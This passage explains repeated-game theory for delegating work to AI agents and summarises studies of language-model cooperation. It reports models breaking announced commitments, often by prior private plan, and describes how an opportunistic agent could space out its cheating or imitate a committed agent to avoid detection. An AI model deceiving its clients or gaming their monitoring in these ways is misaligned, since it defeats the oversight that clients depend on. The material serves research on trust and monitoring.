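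Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, prove the general result that if signals meet certain conditions, sufficiently patient players can achieve any payoffs the folk theorem allows under perfect monitoring, except those at the very edge of what is possible. For a long-lived client and agent, the ceiling of 1.67 and the collapse at p = 0.75 and q = 0.5 both disappear. They can get arbitrarily close to payoffs of 2 and 3, although permanent distrust remains an equilibrium.

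The conditions require that the signals distinguish between a player's own actions and show who deviated. First, no action may produce the same pattern of results as another of that player's actions or a mixture of the others. If p equalled q, even an endless record would not reveal cut corners. Second, there must be ways of playing the game in which no deviation by one player produces the same pattern of results as a deviation by another. The invoice case meets this second condition because both sides can see whether the client gave full access, so a run of bad accounts can implicate only the agent.

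Suppose instead that one agent prepares the accounts, another checks them, and everyone sees only whether they balance. If they don't, either agent could be at fault. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a similar prisoner's dilemma, in which a good signal appears with probability 0.9 if both players cooperate, 0.8 if one defects and 0.1 if both defect. Since a bad signal doesn't show who defected, the players can only punish each other together. This lowers their combined payoff, and they can't sustain full cooperation however patient they are. Green and Porter's cartel has the same problem, because a low price doesn't show which firm overproduced.

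The two players can do slightly better by sometimes defecting at random. One defection barely changes the signal, but a second makes a bad signal very likely, so occasional defection by one player makes the other's defection easier to detect. A signal with more possible values is a better remedy. When two players have two actions each, the signal needs at least three possible values to show who deviated.

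### How patient is patient enough?

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin hold the noise fixed and let patience grow without limit. A client needs to know how much patience a given amount of noise requires. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a bound that every equilibrium must satisfy, with long-lived or short-lived clients:

deviation gain ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ].

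The deviation gain is what a player would gain per round by cheating, averaged over the whole relationship. Payoff variance is how much that player's payoff varies from round to round in equilibrium. Detectability measures how far cheating shifts the signals. For each signal, take the difference between its probability with and without cheating, square it, and divide by its probability without cheating. Detectability is the sum of these numbers. With two signals it comes to

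(p − q)²/p + (p − q)²/(1 − p) = (p − q)²/[p(1 − p)].

For p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, detectability is 0.09/0.09 = 1. If we set the payoff variance to 1 for illustration, deterring cheating that gains the agent 1 requires δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.5. If the agent finds a subtler way to cheat that still gains it 1 but produces acceptable results 89% of the time, detectability falls to 0.0001/0.09, or 1/900, and the minimum δ rises to about 0.999.

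The 900 is the number of nights at which the effect of this cheating equals that of ordinary luck. After n nights, the cheating produces 0.01n more bad results on average, while luck alone typically moves the count by 0.3√n, so the effect of cheating is smaller until n = 900. A discount factor of 0.999 means the relationship matters to the agent for about a thousand nights, so the relationship has to last roughly as long as it takes for cheating to show.

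The bound includes payoff variance because an agent whose payoff never changed would have no reason to care about its results. Suppose that on good nights the agent works carefully with full access and gets a payoff of 2, and on all other nights it cuts corners with limited access and gets 1. The fewer bad nights there are, the smaller the variance. With q = 0.6, the bound requires δ to be at least 0.91 for 90% of nights to be good, and at least 0.99 for 99%. With q = 0.89, even 90% requires δ to be at least 0.9999.

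The proof assumes that the agent is deterred from cheating and works out what that requires. The agent's future payoffs must vary with tonight's signal, and they must vary more when the signal reveals less. That variation has to come from actual differences in later payoffs, which must arrive soon enough to matter to an agent who discounts the future. Sugaya and Wolitzky add up these requirements over the whole relationship. A client could make one night matter enormously, but only by making others matter less.

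They illustrate the bound with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection 0, defecting alone 2 and cooperating alone −1. If each player's move shows up correctly 60% of the time, the average payoff cannot exceed 0.87 when the discount factor δ is 0.9. At 55% accuracy, the limit is 0.5 when δ is 0.9 but 0.95 when δ is 0.99.

Meeting the bound is necessary for cooperation but not sufficient. Grim trigger needed δ ≥ 5/6 in the running example, well above 0.5. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.5, the bound requires only δ ≥ 0.75 at a variance of 1, yet short-lived clients cannot sustain any trust. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse. When everyone sees a separate signal about each player, cooperation is possible if detectability is large enough compared with 1 − δ and no signal is extremely rare.

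The gap between the two results can be wide. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma with very frequent moves, an average payoff of 0.9 requires detectability of at least 2(1 − δ), while 339(1 − δ) is enough. Between those levels, neither result shows whether that payoff is possible.

### Variable results and uninformative results

How hard it is to keep an agent honest depends on how far cheating shifts its results compared with how much they vary anyway. An agent whose results vary a lot is therefore not necessarily hard to keep honest. The table gives the agent's best payoff with short-lived clients, where a payoff of 1 means no trust. It assumes that cheating always gains the agent 1.

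| | p | q | Likelihood ratio of a bad result | Agent's best payoff | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4 | 1.67 | 1 |
| Erratic agent, obvious cheating | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.25 | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| Reliable agent, subtle cheating | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.008 |
| Rare failures that suggest cheating | 0.99 | 0.95 | 5 | 1.75 | 0.16 |
| Rare successes that suggest care | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 1 | 0.03 |

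Clients can keep the erratic agent honest even though it fails four nights in ten when it works carefully. They can't keep the reliable agent honest, which fails one night in twenty, because its cheating is hard to detect.

In both of the last two rows, p and q differ by 0.04. When careful work almost never produces a bad result, such as a log entry showing that the agent opened a forbidden file, clients seldom punish a careful agent. Punishment must then be severe, and the agent needs a δ of at least 0.97 to be deterred. When careful work only occasionally produces an impressive result, most careful nights look the same as careless ones. Clients would have to punish the agent whenever that result was missing, which happens on 95% of careful nights, so the agent would have nothing to lose by being careless.

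For the same reason, the two kinds of grading error have very different effects. The running example's p and q can come from a lenient grader that passes one in five incorrect accounts. A perfect grader would give p = 0.875 and q = 0.5, the chances that careful and careless work are correct. The likelihood ratio of a bad result would still be 4, so the agent's best payoff would stay at 1.67, and only the δ needed for trust would change, falling from 0.83 to 0.80.

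If the grader instead catches every incorrect account but rejects one in five correct ones, then p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, the likelihood ratio is 2, and trust collapses. Lenient errors pass the same share of bad work from careful and careless agents, while harsh errors fall mostly on careful agents. With the error rates that Datacurve found in SWE-Bench Pro's graders and the same chances of correct work, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.8, which is too low for short-lived clients to sustain trust.

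Checking more often can also make cooperation harder. Suppose the client checks the work four times a night instead of once, and the agent decides each time whether to cut corners. If q is 0.75 at each check, detectability is 0.25 per check, so the four checks together carry as much information as the single one. But the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2.5 and the agent's best payoff from 1.67 to 1.33, and with nine checks and q = 0.8, trust can't be sustained.

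Abreu and colleagues showed that in repeated partnerships with perfect monitoring, shortening each round has the same effect as lowering the interest rate, because both make future payoffs matter more. Under imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always helps cooperation, but once the rate is low, shorter rounds hurt it. Reporting results sooner also hurts cooperation, so delaying reviews can help.

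### When each side sees something different

When signals are private, the players have no shared record. Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound still applies, because they derive it for a game in which a neutral mediator sees every signal and privately advises each player. However the same signals are divided among them, players without the mediator can sustain no more cooperation than they could with one, and they may sustain less.

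Players lose little if they see nearly the same thing. Hörner and Olszewski (2006) prove in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?* that a version of the folk theorem holds when monitoring is private but almost public.

Cooperation is difficult to sustain when a player's signal carries no information about what the other player saw. Suppose agents A and B do work for each other every day, and each judges the other's work with a private test. They are in an equilibrium where both work carefully, and one day A's work fails B's test. Since A always works carefully in this equilibrium, B knows the failure was bad luck. A doesn't know about the failure and expects things to go on as before. B has no reason to retaliate, because that would only disrupt a relationship that is going well. But A has an incentive to work carefully only if B would retaliate after a failure.

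Theorists avoid this problem by making B exactly indifferent between retaliating and continuing to cooperate, so that B is willing to base its choice on the test result. Matsushima proved a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma in this setting in 2004. But this indifference depends on the exact value of δ.

Cavounidis and colleagues ask which equilibria remain if nobody knows that value. They consider only strategies that are optimal for every sufficiently high δ, and call an equilibrium in such strategies a Blackwell equilibrium. Under perfect monitoring, a folk theorem still holds. If signals are private and independent given the players' actions, the players can only repeat the one-round equilibrium in every round. This result covers the prisoner's dilemma and the product-choice game, on which the delegation game is based.

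AI agents rarely know δ exactly, because it depends partly on when a client will switch to a newer model or a cheaper supplier. But the theorem's other assumptions are harder to meet. It assumes that the players' signals are independent, which Cavounidis and colleagues call a special case. If A and B can both tell that a day's work was unusually hard, their signals aren't independent and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also requires each player's observations of the other to be noisy, but the invoice agent can see for certain whether it still has access. The result is therefore a warning mainly for agents that judge each other's work by separate, unshared tests.

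### Large groups

In a large group, even a public signal may reveal too little about each member. Suppose a hundred agents share a task, and an alarm goes off whenever at least one of them cuts corners or slips by accident. If nobody slips by accident, the alarm can keep a group of any size honest, because one agent cutting corners is enough to set it off. If each agent slips 1% of the time, the alarm goes off in 63% of rounds even when all of them try to be careful. With a thousand agents it goes off in almost every round, and one agent cutting corners barely changes how often that happens.

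*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) turns this into a general limit on cooperation in groups whose members make independent errors. The paper measures the information in the signals by channel capacity, the largest expected reduction in uncertainty that the signals can provide about what the individual members produced. If channel capacity per member is much smaller than 1 − δ, the members behave on average almost as they would in a single round. Sustaining cooperation in a group twice as large therefore requires roughly twice as much information, or members who are twice as patient. The limit also applies to private monitoring.

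Separate ratings for each member, like those on eBay, provide more information as the group grows, while a single measure of the group's output does not. The group can also save effort by inspecting members at random. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that random audits use limited information close to optimally, falling short by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the group's size.

Having many clients does not create this problem. In one of their examples, a seller chooses between high and low quality, and any number of buyers decide whether to buy. Only the seller is tempted to cheat, so only the seller needs to be monitored. The invoice agent could likewise serve ten thousand clients. The limit matters for teams in which every agent would gain by leaving the work to the others.

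Punishing the whole team is far less effective than punishing individuals. The best collective punishment penalises everyone when the number of good individual results falls below a threshold. In a large team, one agent's conduct almost never determines whether the team meets the threshold. The threshold must also be very low, or honest teams would be punished constantly. A low threshold reduces each agent's influence even more, so the punishment must be larger to compensate.

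Suppose each agent's result misrepresents its conduct 10% of the time, cheating gains 1 unit, and payoffs range over 3 units. By Sugaya and Wolitzky's approximation, cooperation then requires the future to matter to each agent for at least about 3 rounds in a team of 100, 490 rounds in a team of 1,000, and 5 × 10²² rounds in a team of 10,000, where the number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). Sugaya and Wolitzky point to Quebec's maple syrup producers, a legal cartel with more than 7,000 members. The cartel monitors each producer's sales and can fine rule-breakers or impound their syrup, so it doesn't need to threaten everyone with a price war.

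Cooperation is also harder to sustain when some members never cooperate. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) studies large groups in which members are randomly matched to play the prisoner's dilemma and some may always defect. If players are anonymous and the number of constant defectors is sufficiently uncertain, cooperation is impossible. Making identities visible helps only if the group is not too large. At δ = 0.99, cooperation still fails in groups much larger than 10,000. Splitting into smaller groups can preserve cooperation, but members then lose the benefits of trading with people in other groups.

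## Do language-model agents cooperate in repeated games?

Equilibrium analysis shows which strategies would be stable among agents that understand a game and care only about its payoffs, but not which strategies a language model will choose. Researchers have begun to measure what models choose. In most of their experiments, however, every player sees exactly what the others did, so the experiments test the effects of repetition more than those of noisy monitoring.

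### Repetition compared with other arrangements

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition with several other ways of encouraging cooperation. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points.

Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played three games. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pool that grows by half and is shared equally, so each does best by letting the others pay. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5 and both receive the lower one. If the prices differ, the player who named the lower one also takes $2 from the other, so each wants to undercut the other until both reach $2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest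 and the other decides whether to share the returns. This is the delegation game with different numbers. The investor is in the client's position, and only the other player is tempted to cheat.

In the repeated version, each round had a 0.8 probability of being followed by another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. The models saw everyone's actions from the last three rounds. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in all four games when the probability of another round is at least 0.625, so it could have done so here.

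Under the two reputation systems, each player met a new partner every round. One system showed the partner's recent actions, and the other also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. A mediator is a third party that players can allow to choose for them. It might, for example, cooperate only if every player has delegated to it. A contract commits players to payments that depend on each player's actions. The models proposed mediators and contracts themselves and then voted on them.

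The table scales average payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates fully.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None (one round) | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
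| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models generally defected in the one-round games, but GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024, cooperated about half the time in every game except public goods.

The last column shows the results of a simulation in which users keep switching to whichever models earn more. Each model starts with an equal share of the population, and its share grows or shrinks with its payoff over 1,000 steps, but the way it plays stays the same. With repetition, the average rises from 0.59 to 0.99 because models that cooperate reliably with each other earn more and displace the rest. In the one-round games, the average falls because cooperators earn less.

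The 0.99 therefore applies to the models that survive selection. Against those same populations, GPT-4o would score 0.64 and Qwen3-30B 0.62. A client hiring from an open marketplace may meet any model, so its situation is closer to the first column.

In theory, every arrangement in the table except the single round can sustain full cooperation, but the results for reputation were poor. The models punished bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet, so a good record brought no reward. In 58% of decisions under reputation, their written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about what others intended or would do.

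Cooperation under reputation also improved when the game was likely to end sooner, contrary to the theory's prediction. Under repetition, varying the probability of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma. This is consistent with the theory, because all these values are above the required 1/2.

In all of these games, players always knew what the others had done, and a contract could tie payments directly to players' actions, so none of the results concerns noisy monitoring. In the invoice case, the equivalent would be that the client knew every morning whether the agent had worked carefully, with p = 1 and q = 0.

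### Promises

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested whether agents do what they tell each other they will do. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan, including what it would announce. The agents then announced their intended actions one after another, without being bound by them, and each chose what to do. Afterwards, every agent saw all the actions and payoffs and rated the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Each agent saw its own ratings again when it planned the next round.

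When all five agents ran on the same model, the share of broken announcements depended heavily on the game.

| Model | Fewest broken | Most broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (weakest link) | 96.7% (diner's dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (weakest link) | 61.9% (volunteer's dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (tragedy of the commons) | 98.6% (El Farol bar) |

In the weakest-link game, the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward, so players gain little by misleading each other. In the diner's dilemma, the group splits a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each member to order the expensive meal. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone loses unless at least one player makes a sacrifice. In the El Farol bar game, the bar is worth visiting only if fewer than half the group go. In the tragedy of the commons, the agents share a lake whose fish stock collapses if they overfish.

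In the groups that broke the most announcements, over 90% of the breaches were already in the private plan, compared with only 4.5% for GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma. Shi and colleagues caution that the model also generates the written plan, which may not reflect how it reached its decision.

An agent can break its announcement without betraying the others. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one, and each got 2.00 per round. Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, and each got 2.99. A client that counted only broken announcements would rate the two groups as equally bad.

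Promise-keeping followed four patterns as the games repeated. Some groups did not change. GPT-5.2, for example, broke 90% to 100% of its announcements in every round of the diner's dilemma. Other groups quickly became more honest. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the same game, 6% in the second and 12% to 28% after that. Others improved gradually. In the weakest-link game, Llama broke 72% of its announcements at first and 10% after ten rounds. GPT-5.2 became less honest in the volunteer's dilemma, where it broke 10% of its announcements in the first round and at least 33% by the fifth.

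More honest announcements did not necessarily lead to more cooperation. When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played the diner's dilemma together, both at first promised the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing the expensive meal. Their trust ratings of each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, while their payoffs stayed at 2.00, the level of mutual defection. The ratings measured whether announcements were accurate, which is useful to know but is not what the invoice client needs from its agent.

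In groups that mixed models, some agents also did consistently worse than the others. One Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 per round in the diner's dilemma, compared with 2.37 for the others. Among four Claude agents it averaged 0.02, compared with 2.62. The gap lasted from the first round through the tenth, although the Llama agent could have got about 2 by ordering the expensive meal too. Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments when the other models didn't. Its losses grew when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

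The gaps were much smaller in the other five games, but the diner's dilemma still shows that repetition protects an agent only if that agent responds to being cheated. The Llama agent kept cooperating despite having a perfect record of what the others did.

### What errors do

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, added errors to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet described complete strategies in words rather than choosing each move, and GPT-4o turned the descriptions into computer programs. The researchers asked each model for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts. One prompt described the game directly, another also had the model criticise and revise its strategy, and the third disguised the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation.

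The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so mutual cooperation earned each player 3 a round. In the noisy matches, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. The table shows what cooperative strategies earned per round against each other. For comparison, the last three rows give the long-run averages for pairs of simple strategies under the same conditions.

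| | No errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct prompt | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o, revised | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| GPT-4o, disguised game | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct prompt | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, revised | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, disguised game | 2.64 | 2.51 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one defection in three | 3.00 | 2.74 |
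| Always trying to cooperate | 3.00 | 2.89 |

GPT-4o's strategies did nearly as well as generous tit-for-tat, and matched it when the game was disguised. Claude's strategies did worse than even ordinary tit-for-tat under two of the three prompts. Many of them compared their own running total with the opponent's, and a strategy that retaliates whenever it falls behind would retaliate even when it fell behind by chance. Claude did much better when the prompt described a realistic situation, which Willis and colleagues interpret as a sign that it better understood that a hostile move might be accidental.

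They also simulated competition between the three kinds of strategy in a population of 12 players, four of each kind. A copy of a successful player repeatedly replaced a randomly chosen player until only one kind remained. If payoffs made no difference, aggressive strategies would take over in a third of the runs. Without errors, depending on the prompt, they took over in 13% to 19% of runs for GPT-4o and 4% to 16% for Claude. With errors, they took over in 16% to 28% of runs for GPT-4o and 15% to 37% for Claude.

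Willis and colleagues suggest that errors help to hide aggression, because a victim can no longer be sure that a defection was deliberate. But even with errors, aggressive strategies earned no more than cooperative ones against any kind of opponent. Errors mostly narrowed the difference in payoffs, which leaves more to chance and pulls every figure towards one third. On this reading, errors weaken the selection against aggression without giving it an advantage.

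Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, again reversing 10% of moves. Errors made aggressive takeovers more common for all twelve combinations of model and prompt. These takeovers occurred in 2% to 27% of runs without errors and 14% to 40% of runs with them. The highest rate, 40%, was for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the disguised game. Over 500 runs, that is too far above one third to be chance, so aggression probably did have an advantage in this case.

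The starting population mattered even more once there were errors. With the direct prompt and eight of the 12 players starting as aggressive, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies took over in 12% of runs without errors and 60% of runs with them. Across all 12 combinations, aggressive strategies took over in 52% to 77% of runs with errors, around the 67% expected by chance.

It is unclear whether errors affect newer models less. Errors reduced the share of runs won by cooperative strategies by an average of 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Zúñiga Bolívar finds that sampling error could explain the difference. The drop was about 15 points for GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures also come from a single set of 75 strategies for each model and prompt, and another set from the same model might perform differently.

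Both studies use errors in acting, so both players see every move as it was actually played, which the invoice client never does.

### The same game in different words

The layout of a prompt can affect what a language model does more than payoffs, patience or signals, the only things that matter in the theory. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of identical models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt described the player as strategic, focused on its long-term payoff and alert to patterns it could exploit. The researchers wrote this description as a short paragraph, a bulleted list or a table.

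GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when it read the paragraph and in 23.0% when it read the list. By comparison, reversing one move in eight in the human experiments described earlier lowered cooperation only from 78% to 59%. The next table shows the largest change in cooperation, in percentage points, from varying each part of the prompt. An asterisk marks changes too large to attribute to chance.

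| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the player's description | 75.2* | 77.7* | 36.0* | 7.7* |
| Wording of the game | 19.3* | 3.3* | 9.0 | 8.8* |
| Format of the history | 6.2* | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

The game was worded in neutral terms, in moral terms such as "exploit", or in terms of risk. The history was shown as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. These changes usually mattered less than the layout of the player's description.

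The three descriptions were not worded identically. The list gives "Stay strategic and competitive" its own line, whereas the paragraph mentions staying competitive in a closing clause. That emphasis may explain part of the effect. But someone configuring an agent could easily make the same change without expecting it to affect the agent's honesty.

Switching from the paragraph to the list usually had a larger effect when a model played a copy of itself than when it played simple programmed opponents. GPT-5.2's cooperation changed by an average of 27 points against four such programs and by 75 points against a copy. A player that defects slightly more often provokes its partner, whose response provokes it in turn. Claude and Gemini also showed a larger effect against copies of themselves, but DeepSeek showed a smaller one.

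The prompts also specified exactly ten rounds. Backward reasoning from the last round leaves constant defection as the only equilibrium, yet GPT-5.2 cooperated almost throughout when its prompt included the paragraph. That cooperation can't be evidence that repetition had made honesty the better strategy. An agent that looks trustworthy in tests with one prompt may behave differently with another, even if its payoffs and clients stay the same.

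### How models come to trust a partner

The threat of losing access works only if the client notices bad results and responds. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured how much language models check a teammate's work as that teammate's record develops.

Four agents have to escape from a room by submitting a four-part password, and each agent can solve one part. An agent can pay a coin to check another's part. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, but if nobody submits a password, a random agent dies. Three of the agents run on the model under test. The fourth follows a script that determines when its answers are wrong. The others never see directly that an answer is wrong, and have to infer it from conflicting answers or a teammate's death. The teams play a series of games, and Chen compares how often each model checks others' parts when it remembers earlier games and when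 it doesn't.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The figures are the average number of checks per game on all teammates, counting only games in which the scripted partner was right. Four models checked 60% to 85% less once the partner had proved reliable, while the two smaller models changed little. After a single early failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro went on checking as much as if it had no history, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended up checking no more than it did with a flawless partner.

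Models lost some of their trust in a partner that was right for three games and then wrong in the next two. Opus went from 1.3 checks per game to 2.5, and Sonnet from 2.2 to 2.9. After a failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed more of their checks at the agent responsible, while the two Claude models spread theirs over the whole team, including agents that had made no mistakes.

Trust returned more slowly than it had formed, and the timing of failures affected whom the models checked. After two failures in a row at the start, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the culprit, compared with 24% when the two failures were four games apart. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly differed.

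If honest failures occur independently, two in a row are no more suspicious than two far apart. Reacting mainly to clusters of failures is like punishing only after two bad results in a row, which a strategic agent can exploit by spacing out its cheating. Chen's scripted partner had no strategy, so the experiment can't show whether a model would notice this. Chen ran only five or ten series of games for each condition, so the smaller differences between models are uncertain.

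Checking more did not make the teams safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and had the lowest score in every scenario, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody submitted a password. GPT-5.1 checked little and had the highest score in every scenario. That ranking depends on the size of the game's penalty for delay, and a client with time to spare would lose less by checking everything.

### Gossip and shared reputations

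A client hiring an agent for the first time has to rely on what others report. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gossip can support cooperation between agents that never meet again. In its main game, one agent decides whether to give up something so that another gains more, and agents alternate between the giving and receiving roles.

Without gossip, six of the eight models tested never gave anything. GPT-4o Mini gave 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. The researchers then let each recipient send the whole group a message about how the other agent had behaved, in a tone ranging from praise to harsh criticism. The models now cooperated as follows:

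| Model | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, with reasoning | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% |
| o4-mini | 98% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, without reasoning | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% |

The last three figures varied widely across the five repetitions. The games were also short. The prompts described a game with no fixed end, but the reported scores imply that each agent decided only four times whether to give.

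The models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models followed the incentives most closely. They mostly did not cooperate when the game had a known end, even with gossip, and cooperated more when future payoffs counted for more. Some of the other models cooperated even when it could not benefit them. When gossiping about a defection, reasoning models usually criticised the defector, while the others mostly commented neutrally. Neutral comments about defections make a public record less informative.

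Gossip can also be false. Two agents were made to always defect, praise each other and slander everyone else. With most of the models, the other agents still earned more than these two because they compared the gossip with their own experience. Replacing messages with a 0 or 1 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents had agreed on what the numbers meant, and several models did worse even with that agreement.

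These results look much better than those for reputation in CoopEval, where the models saw partners' past actions but no one's judgement of them. An explicit judgement may help a model interpret a partner's record. But the two studies used different games, models and prompts, so the comparison can't establish that it does.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) combines gossip with partner choice. In its system, RepuNet, each agent keeps a written opinion and a score from −1 to 1 for itself and every agent it has met or heard about, and uses these to decide which agents to stay connected to. In a prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing task and an investment game, cooperation lasted with RepuNet but broke down without it. Agents with good reputations formed tight clusters and cut off those that exploited others. Removing any one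 part of the system reduced cooperation, so neither gossip nor partner choice alone explains the result.

Ren and colleagues also found that their agents preferred to pass on praise rather than criticism, and they contrast this with human behaviour. If bad experiences go unreported, an agent that cuts corners keeps a better record than it deserves, which has the same effect as raising q.

### What remains untested

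Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer generations of models since these experiments. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the strategies in the first study that included errors in play, and the second such study already used their successors. Across several generations, models usually defect in a single round and can cooperate over many. But the exact rates vary so much with the model and the prompt that they are a poor guide to what current agents would do.

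None of these experiments puts a language model in the position of the invoice client, who sees only sometimes misleading results from an agent that gains by cutting corners. Zúñiga Bolívar and Willis et al. include errors, but their players still see every move. Chen's agents have to infer failures from clues, but their partner has nothing to gain by failing. In the gossip experiments, the agent that sends a report knows exactly what happened. The studies also didn't vary how much more likely a bad result is after cheating than after careful work, which determines whether trust can survive.

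A direct test could use the delegation game with a succession of one-time clients. Careful work would give an acceptable result 90% of the time, and the experimenter would raise the success rate for cutting corners from 60% towards 80%. Theory predicts that incentives can sustain trust at 60% if the agent is patient enough, but not at 80%, however patient it is. If the models kept trusting and working carefully beyond that point, something other than the threat of losing future work would be keeping them honest. The experimenter would then have to repeat the test with differently worded prompts to find out whether it was a stable disposition.

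## How long does a good track record last?

The limits on cooperation so far assume clients know the agent is opportunistic. Suppose instead that clients think there is a small chance, say 5%, that the agent is committed, meaning it works carefully every night whatever the payoffs. An opportunistic agent can then gain by passing for a committed one.

### Imitating an honest agent

The idea comes from a puzzle about a chain store with branches in many towns. A competitor in each town decides in turn whether to open a shop. The chain can respond with a price war, which costs it money in that town but might deter competitors elsewhere. If everyone knows the chain's payoffs and which town comes last, fighting never pays, by the same backward reasoning that rules out trust in a game with a known last round. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts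 in the same year, showed that this argument fails if competitors see even a small chance that the chain prefers to fight. An ordinary chain then fights early competitors to look like one that prefers fighting.

The same thing happens in the delegation game. Suppose monitoring is perfect, the agent does not discount the future, and the agent and its clients know there will be exactly 100 rounds. If there is a 5% chance that the agent is committed, one equilibrium works as follows.

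1. In round 100 an opportunist cuts corners, so the client trusts the agent only if it is at least 50% sure that the agent is committed.
2. In round 99 an opportunist sometimes works carefully in order to win trust in round 100. It does so just often enough that a careful round leaves the client 50% sure. A client that starts round 99 only 25% sure can then expect careful work half the time, which is enough for trust.
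3. Each earlier round halves the requirement again, to 12.5% in round 98, 6.25% in round 97 and about 3.1% in round 96.

Since the prior of 5% is more than 3.1%, clients trust the agent in the first 96 rounds. An opportunist works carefully in the first 95 and starts to cut corners occasionally in round 96. With a prior of 1%, it would still work carefully through round 93.

After 95 flawless rounds, clients still think there is only a 5% chance that the agent is committed, because both types would have behaved identically so far. That small chance gave even an uncommitted agent a reason to be honest.

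### How long can clients go on doubting?

Noise makes imitation slower, because a careful agent sometimes gets bad results. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, proved that imitation still works for a patient enough agent. If clients assign any positive probability to the committed type, and results reveal conduct in the long run, the agent's average payoff in every equilibrium is at least close to what it would get by publicly binding itself to careful work, which is 2 in the delegation game.

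Mailath and Samuelson present a short proof by Gossner about the number of nights on which clients could still withhold trust from an agent that works carefully every night. The proof measures a forecast's error by its relative entropy, which is the average of ln(true probability ÷ forecast probability), weighted by the true probabilities. This is zero for a perfect forecast and positive for any other.

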